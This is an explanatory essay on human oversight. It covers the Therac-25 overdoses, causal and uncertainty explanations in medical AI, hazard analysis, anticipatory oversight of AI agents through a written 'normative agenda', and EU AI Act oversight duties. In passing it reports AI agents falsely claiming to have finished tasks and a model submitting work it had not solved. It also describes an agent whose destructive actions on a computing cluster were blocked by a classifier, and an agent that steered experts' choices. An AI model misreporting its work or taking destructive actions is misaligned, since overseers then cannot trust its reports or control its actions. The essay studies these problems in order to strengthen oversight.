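An interface gives someone control over a machine only if it shows what the machine is doing and lets them change it in time. The interface of the Therac-25 radiation machine did neither for its operators. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in more detail than the other accidents, because the centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, had worked out how to reproduce them.

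### The accidents at Tyler

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter then evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays. This beam's current was about 100 times that used for electron treatment, according to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the article. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The main danger was that the machine would fire the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position. Manufacturers had traditionally prevented this with electromechanical interlocks, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software checks.

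On 21 March 1986 a man came for his ninth treatment, an electron dose of 180 rads to his upper back. The operator left the room, typed in the prescription and noticed that she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

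The software had missed part of her correction. One routine read the mode, set the beam to match and then spent about eight seconds adjusting magnets. It checked for edits only at the start of the adjustment, and she typed fast enough to finish her edit before the adjustment ended. A separate routine registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine was ready to fire an X-ray-strength beam through the electron equipment, while the screen showed an ordinary electron treatment. The program apparently had no check that compared the two settings.

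Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The dose saturated the sensors that should have measured it, so they gave a low reading. The operator saw "Malfunction 54" and a display showing that the machine had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. He died five months later.

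The operator's decision to continue was reasonable given what she could see. The machine classified the fault as a "pause", which an operator could clear with one key up to five times, while a more serious "suspend" required a complete reset. A sheet on the machine described the code only as a "dose input 2" error. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could neither see nor hear the patient.

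She was also used to harmless stoppages. *The Operator Interface*, another sidebar, reports that a therapist at a different clinic counted an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. It also quotes an operator involved in an overdose, who had thought overdoses were virtually impossible because she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms".

Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and with her help Hager discovered that the overdose happened only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as experienced operators do.

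Hattab presents the Therac-25 as a classic case of a bad interface, but Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue". The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but separate hardware circuits prevented its beam from turning on, so students in Chicago who edited entries in unusual ways only blew fuses.

A clearer message might have stopped the operator from pressing "P", but the first overdose came before any message appeared. A better screen could not have displayed the true dose either, because the sensors had failed to measure it. The manufacturer eventually added a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after one pulse if the radiation is unsafe. According to BTW Media, it also changed pauses to suspends, so operators could no longer continue by pressing a single key.

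### What a feature-importance score leaves out

Unlike the Therac-25, which followed rules that its programmer had written, many newer medical systems learn patterns from data, so their developers often add an explanation of each output. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, score each input by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. Hattab objects that these scores reflect correlations, whereas people who ask "why?" usually want to know what would have led to a different outcome.

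His example is a diagnostic model that gives fever a high score. The score shows that the model associates fever with the disease, but a doctor cannot tell from it whether fever causes the disease or an unobserved third factor causes both.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a hidden infection. It gives 160 of them a fever, and it damages the kidneys of half of those with a fever and half of those without. Of the other 800 patients, 80 have a fever for some other reason and none has kidney damage. Let X be whether a patient has a fever and Y be kidney damage. Fever is a strong predictor of kidney damage. Among the 240 patients with a fever, 80 have kidney damage, so P(Y|fever) is 33%. Among the 760 without one, 20 do, so P(Y|no fever) is about 3%.

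Now suppose the hospital gives everyone a drug that removes fever but does nothing to the infection. Researchers write do(X) when someone sets X from outside instead of just observing it. The infection still damages the kidneys of 100 of the 1,000 patients, so P(Y|do(no fever)) is 10%, the same as the overall rate without the drug. If z stands for whether a patient is infected, the two quantities are:

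P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) P(z|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) P(z)

Observing that a patient has no fever lowers the probability of infection from 20% to about 5%, but removing a fever with a drug does not lower it. A model that relied on temperature would cut a treated patient's predicted risk from 33% to 3%, even though his kidneys were in as much danger as before.

This criticism matters most when a doctor is choosing a treatment. For diagnosis, a symptom can be excellent evidence without causing anything. Feature scores can also reveal that a model is using the wrong evidence, as with the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. But a radiologist cannot use them to determine whether a catheter procedure would do her patient more good than harm.

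Hattab wants interfaces to offer counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, either for the software or for the patient. Engineers can test a claim about the software, such as "The detector would not have marked this bulge if a small artery had been visible at its tip", by editing the image. Testing "The patient would not have had a stroke without the catheter procedure" requires medical knowledge of causes, because it is about the patient. A doctor who confused the two kinds might treat a patient's fever to improve the software's score.

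### Noisy data and unfamiliar cases

Hattab also complains that explanations often make a guess look like a fact. He wants interfaces to show both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

Suppose the aneurysm detector gives a probability of 50% on each of two scans. One is blurred because the patient moved, and the other is sharp but comes from a type of scanner that wasn't in the training data. Engineers can often tell such cases apart by training several versions of a model and comparing their answers. Ten versions might all give about 50% on the blurred scan but split on the unfamiliar one, with five giving 95% and five giving 5%.

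The average is 50% for both scans, which is an entropy of 1 bit. For the blurred scan, every version is uncertain, so the whole bit comes from noise. For the unfamiliar scan, each version gives a fairly confident prediction, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the versions, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

The radiologist should respond differently to each scan. She should repeat the blurred scan or order another test, because the image lacks the information she needs. Repeating the unfamiliar scan on the same machine would probably produce the same disagreement, so she should ignore the detector's percentage for that scan and rely on her own reading or a colleague's. The hospital should test the detector on scans from that type of scanner before using it on those scans again.

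These estimates can fail too. Ten versions trained on the same data may all make the same mistake with high confidence. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), conducted in a primary care clinic, found that neither the model's confidence nor its entropy was associated with better diagnostic accuracy, even though the model became more confident over time. Displaying such figures would not help doctors decide which diagnoses to question.

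Even accurate figures may have little effect if the display is confusing. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and instead treat the output as simply correct or incorrect. It recommends linking uncertainty to the thresholds at which clinicians would act. For example, a radiologist who would order a second scan whenever the risk exceeds 10% mainly needs to know whether the estimate is clearly above that level.

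### One scan through the Causal-Agency Framework

Hattab's proposed remedy is the Causal-Agency Framework, a design with three layers. The radiologist's suspicious bulge shows how it might work.

The first layer is the causal and uncertainty engine. It uses a structural causal model to estimate the outcomes of different actions, and measures both kinds of uncertainty. For this scan, it might put the probability of an aneurysm at 60% but flag that the scanner is unfamiliar. It would also estimate the patient's risk of a stroke after a catheter procedure and after a second scan.

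**The explanation and intervention module** turns these numbers into statements a doctor can use. Hattab suggests phrases such as "Low confidence, input is novel". The module could add that the detector would not mark the bulge if a small artery were visible at the tip, since that is typical of a harmless infundibulum. It should also adjust the amount of detail to the user and the stakes.

The radiologist works with the third layer, the agency interface. Hattab compares it to a cockpit rather than a dashboard, because the radiologist can act through it as well as read it. She could ask the software for more information, tell it to ignore a feature, run it again with a different hypothesis, or overrule it. If dismissing the mark would leave the patient on the urgent list, the interface should show this before she dismisses it.

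In this case she orders a view from another angle, sees the small artery and reports a harmless infundibulum. The hospital later checks whether she was right and uses the result to improve the explanations.

The engine is the hardest part to build. Suppose doctors mostly choose catheter procedures for patients with fragile arteries, but the hospital's records do not mention fragility. Fragility is then a hidden confounder, and the procedure will look more dangerous than it would be for a typical patient. Hattab accepts that finding such confounders often requires rich background data or data from interventions, such as randomised trials. Training sets usually contain neither. A trial can also be hard to justify when doctors already believe one option is safer.

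Clinicians would need training in causal inference and in interpreting uncertainty, and Hattab warns that without it they may misuse or reject the system. Even a well-trained radiologist could misuse the option to rerun the software by trying hypotheses until its output matched her view. A hospital should therefore record the software's first output and every later attempt.

Nobody has yet shown that the whole framework works. Hattab cites UbiQTree, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty in one family of models, as evidence that part of the engine is feasible. But he accepts that current causal methods are inadequate for the full range of clinical settings, and he reports no test of the three layers together. His framework is a useful list of requirements, but it gives hospitals no evidence that meeting them would reduce errors.

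### Do better displays improve decisions?

Explanations can make advice more persuasive without helping people judge it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of expert users as they worked with a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. Explanations drew their attention to the AI's advice, and participants said they trusted the suggestions more and were more willing to act on them, which is an improvement only if the suggestions are good.

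*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, who valued the features explaining a patient's risk more than the prediction itself. Junior clinicians rated these features especially highly. Diagnostic accuracy was 10% higher with the system, but the comparison included only eight participants, and a difference at least this large would appear about 62% of the time even if the system had no effect (p = 0.619). The study compared using the system with using no AI, so even a clear gain might have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

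The clinic study of a diagnostic AI concluded that giving doctors the model's reasoning traces, another kind of explanation, is unlikely to improve their diagnoses, because the model's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. This is a reasonable inference, but it is based on the model's own performance and not on a comparison of doctors with and without the traces. The conclusion is consistent with *AutoAnalysis*, the second of the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations did not necessarily help people reject an AI's errors.

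A hospital could test its own displays with a design like the one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants see a claim, an AI's verdict on whether it is true and how certain the AI is. One group also sees an explanation of the uncertainty, another an explanation of the verdict, and a third neither. They then choose between using the verdict and doing more research. The verdict is sometimes wrong, and the AI's certainty varies separately. A good display would make radiologists investigate more of the detector's wrong marks without making them investigate more of its correct ones, while a merely persuasive display would make them accept more of both.

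There is less evidence about controls than about displays. In the drone experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues, removing options improved decisions only when it left people a single action. This result gives little support to the idea that more controls produce better decisions, although the options were much simpler than those Hattab proposes. A hospital that adds an override button should test whether people use it in the right cases.

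### Feedback and authority outside the screen

Some of the information that the operator in Tyler needed was at other hospitals. Before her first accident, Therac-25 machines had overdosed patients in Georgia, Ontario and Washington State. The Washington hospital wrote to the manufacturer about its patient's injury. In February 1986, less than a month before the accident in Tyler, the company replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar ones.

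Leveson later developed a way to find such gaps, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt it to AI. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, decide which parts of the system to study and identify the conditions that could lead to a loss.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
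3. For each control action, ask whether harm could follow if someone omits it, does it wrongly, does it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why that might happen, for example because feedback is missing or someone misunderstands the system.

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on software that a Dutch hospital was developing to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Late treatment can kill a baby, but unnecessary antibiotics also do harm. The researchers found twelve potentially unsafe actions in the software's clinical use. For example, a doctor might delay a blood test because no alarm has sounded, or the system might raise so many alarms that doctors start to ignore them.

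The control diagram has two versions. If doctors are free to ignore an alarm, they are at the top and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use the system, the system is above them because it constrains what they do. The alarm could look identical in both cases, so an engineer who studied only the screen would miss that the requirement had taken away some of the doctors' authority.

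The same method could help the radiologist's hospital. Dismissing a false mark is a control action, and it comes too late if the catheter procedure has already begun. The diagram might show that nobody tells her which of the marks she accepted were false, or that her complaints never reach the company that could fix the detector. A new display would solve neither problem unless the hospital also collected the results and sent them to the right people.

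Gaube and colleagues ask a shorter set of questions about the person in charge: whether she has the right information, whether she can notice and interpret it, whether she is able to intervene, and whether intervening is feasible in the circumstances. The operator in Tyler noticed the malfunction message but could not interpret it. A radiologist might understand a warning but have no time to act on it because her department rewards her for accepting the software's output quickly.

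Hazard analysis can also improve a machine before anyone uses it on patients. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a prototype with two robotic arms that would hold patients in position for breast X-rays, which radiographers cannot do themselves because of the radiation. They modelled the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives, and found that many hazards arose from badly timed actions or people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, even when no component had failed.

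The researchers turned these findings into requirements. The robot must show when one of its automatic judgements is still provisional, why it is waiting, and whether it or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next step. A single action by one person must not be enough to start the arms or the X-ray. A request to stop must work whatever the screen is displaying. Manual overrides must not bypass the safety limits. These rules are sensible, but the researchers derived them from a model of the procedure and have not yet tested them in a clinic.

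The last rule conflicts with Hattab's wish to make the user the "final causal agent". The Tyler accidents support the rule, because the operator could continue, and fired the beam again. When stopping is safe, a machine should make it easy to stop and hard to continue. This does not work for a ventilator or an aircraft in flight, where stopping can be as dangerous as carrying on. Designers of such machines need to provide a safe fallback, such as switching to manual control, and make sure someone is ready to take over.

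Rismani and colleagues note that hazard analysis takes time and expertise, and that its results depend on what the analysts choose to include. The Therac-25's manufacturer carried out a safety analysis in 1983, two years before the first known overdose. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis apparently left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

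## How can people control AI agents whose actions they cannot review one by one?

The operator in Tyler and the radiologist each faced one decision at a time. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by planning steps, using tools and taking actions, often without asking anyone before each action, so the person it works for may never face an individual decision she could approve or refuse.

Baum and colleagues, whose 2026 paper develops the idea of anticipatory oversight, illustrate the problem with a secretary agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. It declines meetings only for sound reasons, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar requester or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at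 short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time. Over a week, the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students, whom the group head has a duty to supervise.

### Checking every step or checking the totals

She could approve each reply before the agent sends it. At forty replies an hour and a minute each, this would take forty minutes of every hour, so the agent would save her little time. She would probably also miss the problem, because each refusal looks reasonable by itself.

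She could instead review the totals. Suppose students make 30% of the requests, and the agent declines ten requests a week, six of them from students. If the agent were no more likely to refuse students than anyone else, six or more of the ten refusals would still go to students in about one week in twenty, so one such week is weak evidence of bias. After four such weeks, students account for 24 of the 40 refusals, which would happen by chance in only about one in 12,000 four-week periods. By the time the pattern is this clear, the agent has already turned students away 24 times. She would also have to think of counting students separately, since the total number of refusals would not show the pattern.

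Agents can now take on tasks long enough for such patterns to develop. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, mostly on software tasks. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now succeed half the time on work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. This "time horizon", as METR calls it, was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent runs, and a 50% success rate is too low for much real work.

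Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents inside companies handle much shorter tasks than METR's measurements suggest. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from those measurements are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But enough short tasks can also overwhelm a reviewer. According to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by August 2026 interactive agents at the AI company Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

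Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

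Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

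The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers accept fewer interruptions. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026). He also wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

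Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, rather than because the plans were dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people exercise more judgement over an agent's overall plan than over its separate steps.

### Lessons from supervising machines and people

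Thomas Sheridan, one of the engineers behind the ten-level scale of automation, divided the supervision of a machine into five tasks: planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The more a machine does alone, the harder it is to monitor without slowing it down. Baum and colleagues conclude that an agent's supervisor should put more effort into planning and teaching beforehand, and into learning afterwards.

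Good managers already do something similar. The management theorist Peter Drucker described how a manager delegates a complex task by setting goals and limits, leaving the subordinate to do the work, and assessing the outcome. This works partly because staff absorb an organisation's unwritten norms and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. In principal-agent theory, economists study delegation where the worker knows things that the person in charge does not. Their usual remedies include incentives, which depend on the worker having interests of their own. A bonus would not improve the secretary agent. The danger is that its training may have given it tendencies that conflict with what the group leader wants.

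Baum and colleagues argue that she must therefore write down reasons that a human secretary would pick up on the job. A language model may have learned from its training that professors should make time for students, but this general knowledge does not settle whether a particular student should displace a particular journalist. The model may also fail to apply it. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on ready-made ethical cases but struggled to find the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. For example, a model could miss a student's plea for help in the third paragraph of an email about room bookings.

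### The normative agenda

The normative agenda is a written, revisable statement of the conditions under which the agent may act for her. It is meant to make the agent track her distal reasons, such as her plans, values and professional duties. It has four parts, which might look like this for the secretary agent:

- Purposes: keep her calendar manageable, but give supervision priority over publicity.
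- Authorisation limits: the agent may decline meetings, but may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- Considerations: students depend on her in a way that journalists do not, which should count in cases that the rules do not settle.
- Escalation triggers: ask her before refusing the same student twice, or if students make up more than a third of the week's refusals.

The triggers involve her again before a pattern has continued for a month, but they work only if they are rare. If the agent asks for her approval fifty times a day, she is likely to give it as automatically as Claude Code's users did.

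Much of the agenda follows from her roles. As a supervisor she must make time for students, and as an employee she must follow the university's confidentiality rules. Her duties can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to a funder. The agenda should settle the conflicts she can foresee.

Roles also help answer Veluwenkamp's worry that if everyone has the same moral reasons, tracking cannot show whose reasons a system follows. Baum and colleagues reply that a person's agenda contains the duties she has because of her position. Someone else might agree that students deserve supervision without having a duty to supervise hers. This reply does not help where nobody has a suitable role, and Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the cases their account covers.

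A simple list of rules would not be enough, because reasons have exceptions. The agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. The professor cannot list every such exception in advance, and another conscientious professor might write a different agenda. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to show where she is still undecided and to remain open to challenge by the people it affects.

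### Specification, operation and inspection

She improves the agenda in a repeated cycle. In the specification phase, she writes it, perhaps testing a draft on a simulated inbox. The agent then works within it. In the inspection phase, she compares sequences of the agent's actions with the agenda and revises it. She might inspect briefly each day and more thoroughly every few months, or whenever her duties change.

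Inspection can reveal gaps in the agenda as well as mistakes by the agent. The refusals might show her that she cares more about supervision than the agenda reflects. The agent may have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen times she may realise she wants a stricter rule than the university's. She might also find that a student objects to a policy she had thought was fair.

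This differs from reviewing totals because she has already stated what the totals should look like. But whatever she forgot to state still harms the first students, so the cycle is suited to harms that are small and easy to repair. She can offer a neglected student an extra meeting next week, but she cannot take back a leaked manuscript, so the agenda must include firm limits on irreversible actions from the start.

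Her causal role also changes. Baum and Laux point out that, unlike a supervisor who cancels a particular reply, someone who only sets limits in advance is never a necessary cause of an individual decision, because she influences the process that produces all of them. One way to measure her influence would be to change the agenda, rerun the agent on the same messages and count how many decisions change.

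### What makes the agent follow the agenda?

People can control an agent by writing an agenda only if some mechanism makes the agent comply with it. Baum and colleagues describe three kinds of mechanism and expect designers to combine them.

Alignment shapes the agent's tendencies so that it responds to the considerations in the agenda. Internal containment restricts what the agent can do, whatever its tendencies. In one design, one module works out which types of action are permissible, another chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. External containment adds safeguards outside the agent, such as limited network access, monitors that can stop it, and procedures for handing control to a person.

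Claude Code's classifier works much like an external monitor, blocking actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped the agent from shutting down processes on about two thousand units of a computing cluster and blocked a request to delete training jobs that were still running. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

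The classifier checks each action separately, though, so its success shows little about whether it would catch harms that build up from individually acceptable actions. A similar check on the secretary agent could stop it from emailing a manuscript to a stranger, but might approve each of the 24 refusals. A monitor for those refusals would need to keep a running count, and the purpose of the agenda is to specify what to count.

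Baum and colleagues also require that the group leader be able to express reasons with exceptions, read what the agent did, and change a single consideration without waiting for the developer to retrain the model. A log of a million justifications would not meet the second requirement if she could not realistically read it.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose she writes a good agenda and inspects the agent's work carefully, but the agent exposes a confidential draft through an interaction that nobody could have anticipated. She neither foresaw nor controlled the leak, so there seems to be a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues reply that she is still answerable to the draft's author, because her role required her to guard against leaks. They call this strict moral answerability, using "strict" in the legal sense to mean that it does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

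The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for an action only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. If she could not have foreseen the leak, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that she had no chance to stop that particular message, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

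This reply depends on how broadly the harm is described. She could take precautions against "leaks of confidential work", but perhaps not against "a leak through this previously unknown fault". Almost any accident falls under some broad description, so the account needs her role to determine which description applies. A professor's role does this fairly well if her university has a confidentiality policy, but a role in a new occupation whose duties nobody has settled may not.

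Being answerable does not mean being blameworthy. She might justify the agent's decision, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, such as ignorance that she could not reasonably have avoided. She might also show that preventing this kind of harm was not her duty, or that the agent did not cause the harm. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. She owes the author an answer even if she cannot reconstruct how the agent chose its action.

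### Who answers for which failure?

Which person or company must answer for a failure depends on where in the process it happened. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types.

| Failure | Example with the secretary agent | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never tells the agent that supervision matters. | The group leader |
| Translation | She writes that supervision comes first unless a deadline is at stake, but the software reduces this to a fixed ranking of contacts. | The provider |
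| Compliance | The software represents her priorities correctly, but the agent keeps refusing students anyway. | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern of refusals. | The group leader if she did not look, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

If the group leader could have been expected to do better, she may also be blamed for her failure. A provider's faulty software does not excuse her for ignoring its records.

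The categories are harder to separate in practice. If the agent refuses a meeting with a student who asked for "a quick chat about chapter two", the supervisor may not have explained what counts as supervision, or the software may have misinterpreted a clear instruction. She could add a definition and run the agent again on the same message. If it now accepts the meeting, that suggests her instruction was unclear, and if it still refuses, the software is more likely at fault. She can only run this test if the provider lets her rerun old messages. Otherwise, she might have to answer for faults she cannot diagnose.

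### Luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when someone's responsibility seems to depend on things outside their control. For example, two professors might write equally careless agendas that leave out students. If no student in the first professor's group needs urgent help that term, but a student in the second professor's group fails a thesis after the agent refuses three meetings, only the second professor has a harm to answer for.

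Baum and colleagues accept that luck still matters under their proposal. It now lies more in whether the agenda covers the cases that arise, and less in whether the agent acts well in a particular case. They add that the second professor's duty to answer does not by itself prove that she was at fault, since she might have a good excuse. That protects people who were careful but unlucky, but it does not address the first professor, who was careless and lucky. A university could reduce this unfairness by checking agendas before anything goes wrong.

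### The illusion of control

An agenda with a regular inspection schedule may look like control even if nobody reads the records or changes anything. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and think their requirements make empty procedures easier to spot but do not prevent them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the rejected action goes ahead, from a gate that changes what the software can do next. If the group leader revises the agenda without affecting the agent's behaviour, the agenda is like an advisory review.

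She could also be mistaken about whose judgement the agenda contains. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

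Both options were defensible, so the specialists did not necessarily choose badly, but the result raises a problem for answerability. If the group leader asks the agent to help draft her agenda or summarise its week, she may later give a student the agent's reasons and sincerely believe they are her own. The student would get an explanation without learning whether the group leader had decided anything herself. It might help if she wrote down her priorities before seeing the agent's suggestions, because she would then at least have a record of what changed.

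### Can she tell whether the agent follows the agenda?

An agent's own reports are poor evidence of what it has done. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately tried to make deployed agents fail, and some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes one model that submitted work in every trial but had solved the problem in only 44% of them, according to an independent check. The group leader should therefore inspect the calendar and the sent messages rather than rely on the agent's summary.

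Records show what the agent did, but not whether it tracks the agenda. She could test this with pairs of invented requests, one from a student and one from a journalist, with the same topic, length and notice. If the agent favours the student, she could reverse the priority in the agenda and repeat the test. If it still favours the student, its good behaviour did not come from her instructions, and she has less reason to expect it to follow her next instruction.

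Such tests cover only the situations someone thought to include, and they become outdated when the provider changes the model. To discover harms that nobody has imagined, she still depends on inspection and on students being willing to complain.

### What evidence is missing?

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and report no experiment on it. They list open questions: how people actually write agendas, which interfaces preserve reasons and exceptions, how much activity a person can inspect before losing concentration, and which institutions let affected people object. Their account covers only one person supervising agents in a setting with recognisable duties, and leaves out groups of agents that negotiate with each other and organisations in which several people share control.

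The most useful experiment would compare ways of supervising the same agent. Researchers could give group leaders a simulated month of correspondence containing both obvious errors and harms that build up slowly. Some leaders would approve each action, some would review weekly totals, and others would write and revise an agenda. The researchers could then measure how much harm occurred under each method, how soon the leaders noticed it and how much time they spent supervising. If an agenda helped leaders notice the neglect of students a week earlier but took ten hours to maintain, it might not be worth using.

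Until such evidence exists, it is unclear how much responsibility anyone should give an agent. Baum and colleagues think that existing systems do not yet meet their requirements, and conclude that if a high-risk use needs this kind of oversight, organisations should postpone the use instead of lowering the standard. Postponing can also cause harm, because the people who do the work now may be overworked or make more mistakes than the agent would. An organisation that goes ahead for this reason should be able to show that it compared the harms of waiting with those of using the agent, including harms that appear only after many small decisions.

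## What do civil laws on human oversight require?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, so organisations that use them will not be free to decide for themselves how much oversight is enough. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring or identifying people by their faces at a distance. Other systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that EU safety law already covers, and Annex I lists the relevant laws. The radiologist's detector would normally fall under Annex I, as a medical device.

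### Article 14

Article 14, the Act's main rule on oversight, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The rule also covers the interface, so a detector whose "dismiss" button left the patient on the urgent list without telling the user would be hard to defend.

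Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters particularly where risks persist after the system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. This suggests that a company should not rely on radiologists to make up for a poor detector.

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, the company that sells the detector could add a warning for scans from unfamiliar scanners and tell hospitals to have a second radiologist read those scans.

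The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
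- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

These abilities cover most of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. Understanding and interpreting the system provide knowledge, while overriding and stopping it require causal power. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control. Article 14 does not mention the overseer's intentions, so a radiologist could have all five abilities and still not care whether the marks are right.

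A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But the second check may add almost nothing if the same high score on the screen sways them both. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

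Article 14 may also allow people to control AI agents by setting limits in advance. Baum and colleagues argue that this reduces risk while a system is running, and so is arguably in line with the Article. Their argument is stronger because the person keeps revising the limits during use. But written limits alone would not let anyone override a particular output or stop the agent, so an employer using an agent to screen job applicants would also need those powers.

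### What the deployer must do

Article 14 mostly concerns the system, while Article 26 concerns the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

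The radiologist's hospital would therefore have to do more than name her as the overseer. She might lack authority if she could not dismiss a mark without her manager's approval, and she could argue that she lacked support if she had only two minutes for each scan. However, the Act does not set a minimum time per case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources in carrying out the provider's measures.

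This division of duties can leave the tracing condition unmet. If the provider's instructions are vague or nobody at the hospital reads them, the person responsible for the detector's use will not understand its limits.

### When the duties begin

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Other parts of the Act, including rules on transparency, have applied since its general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

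| Date | What the high-risk rules cover from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
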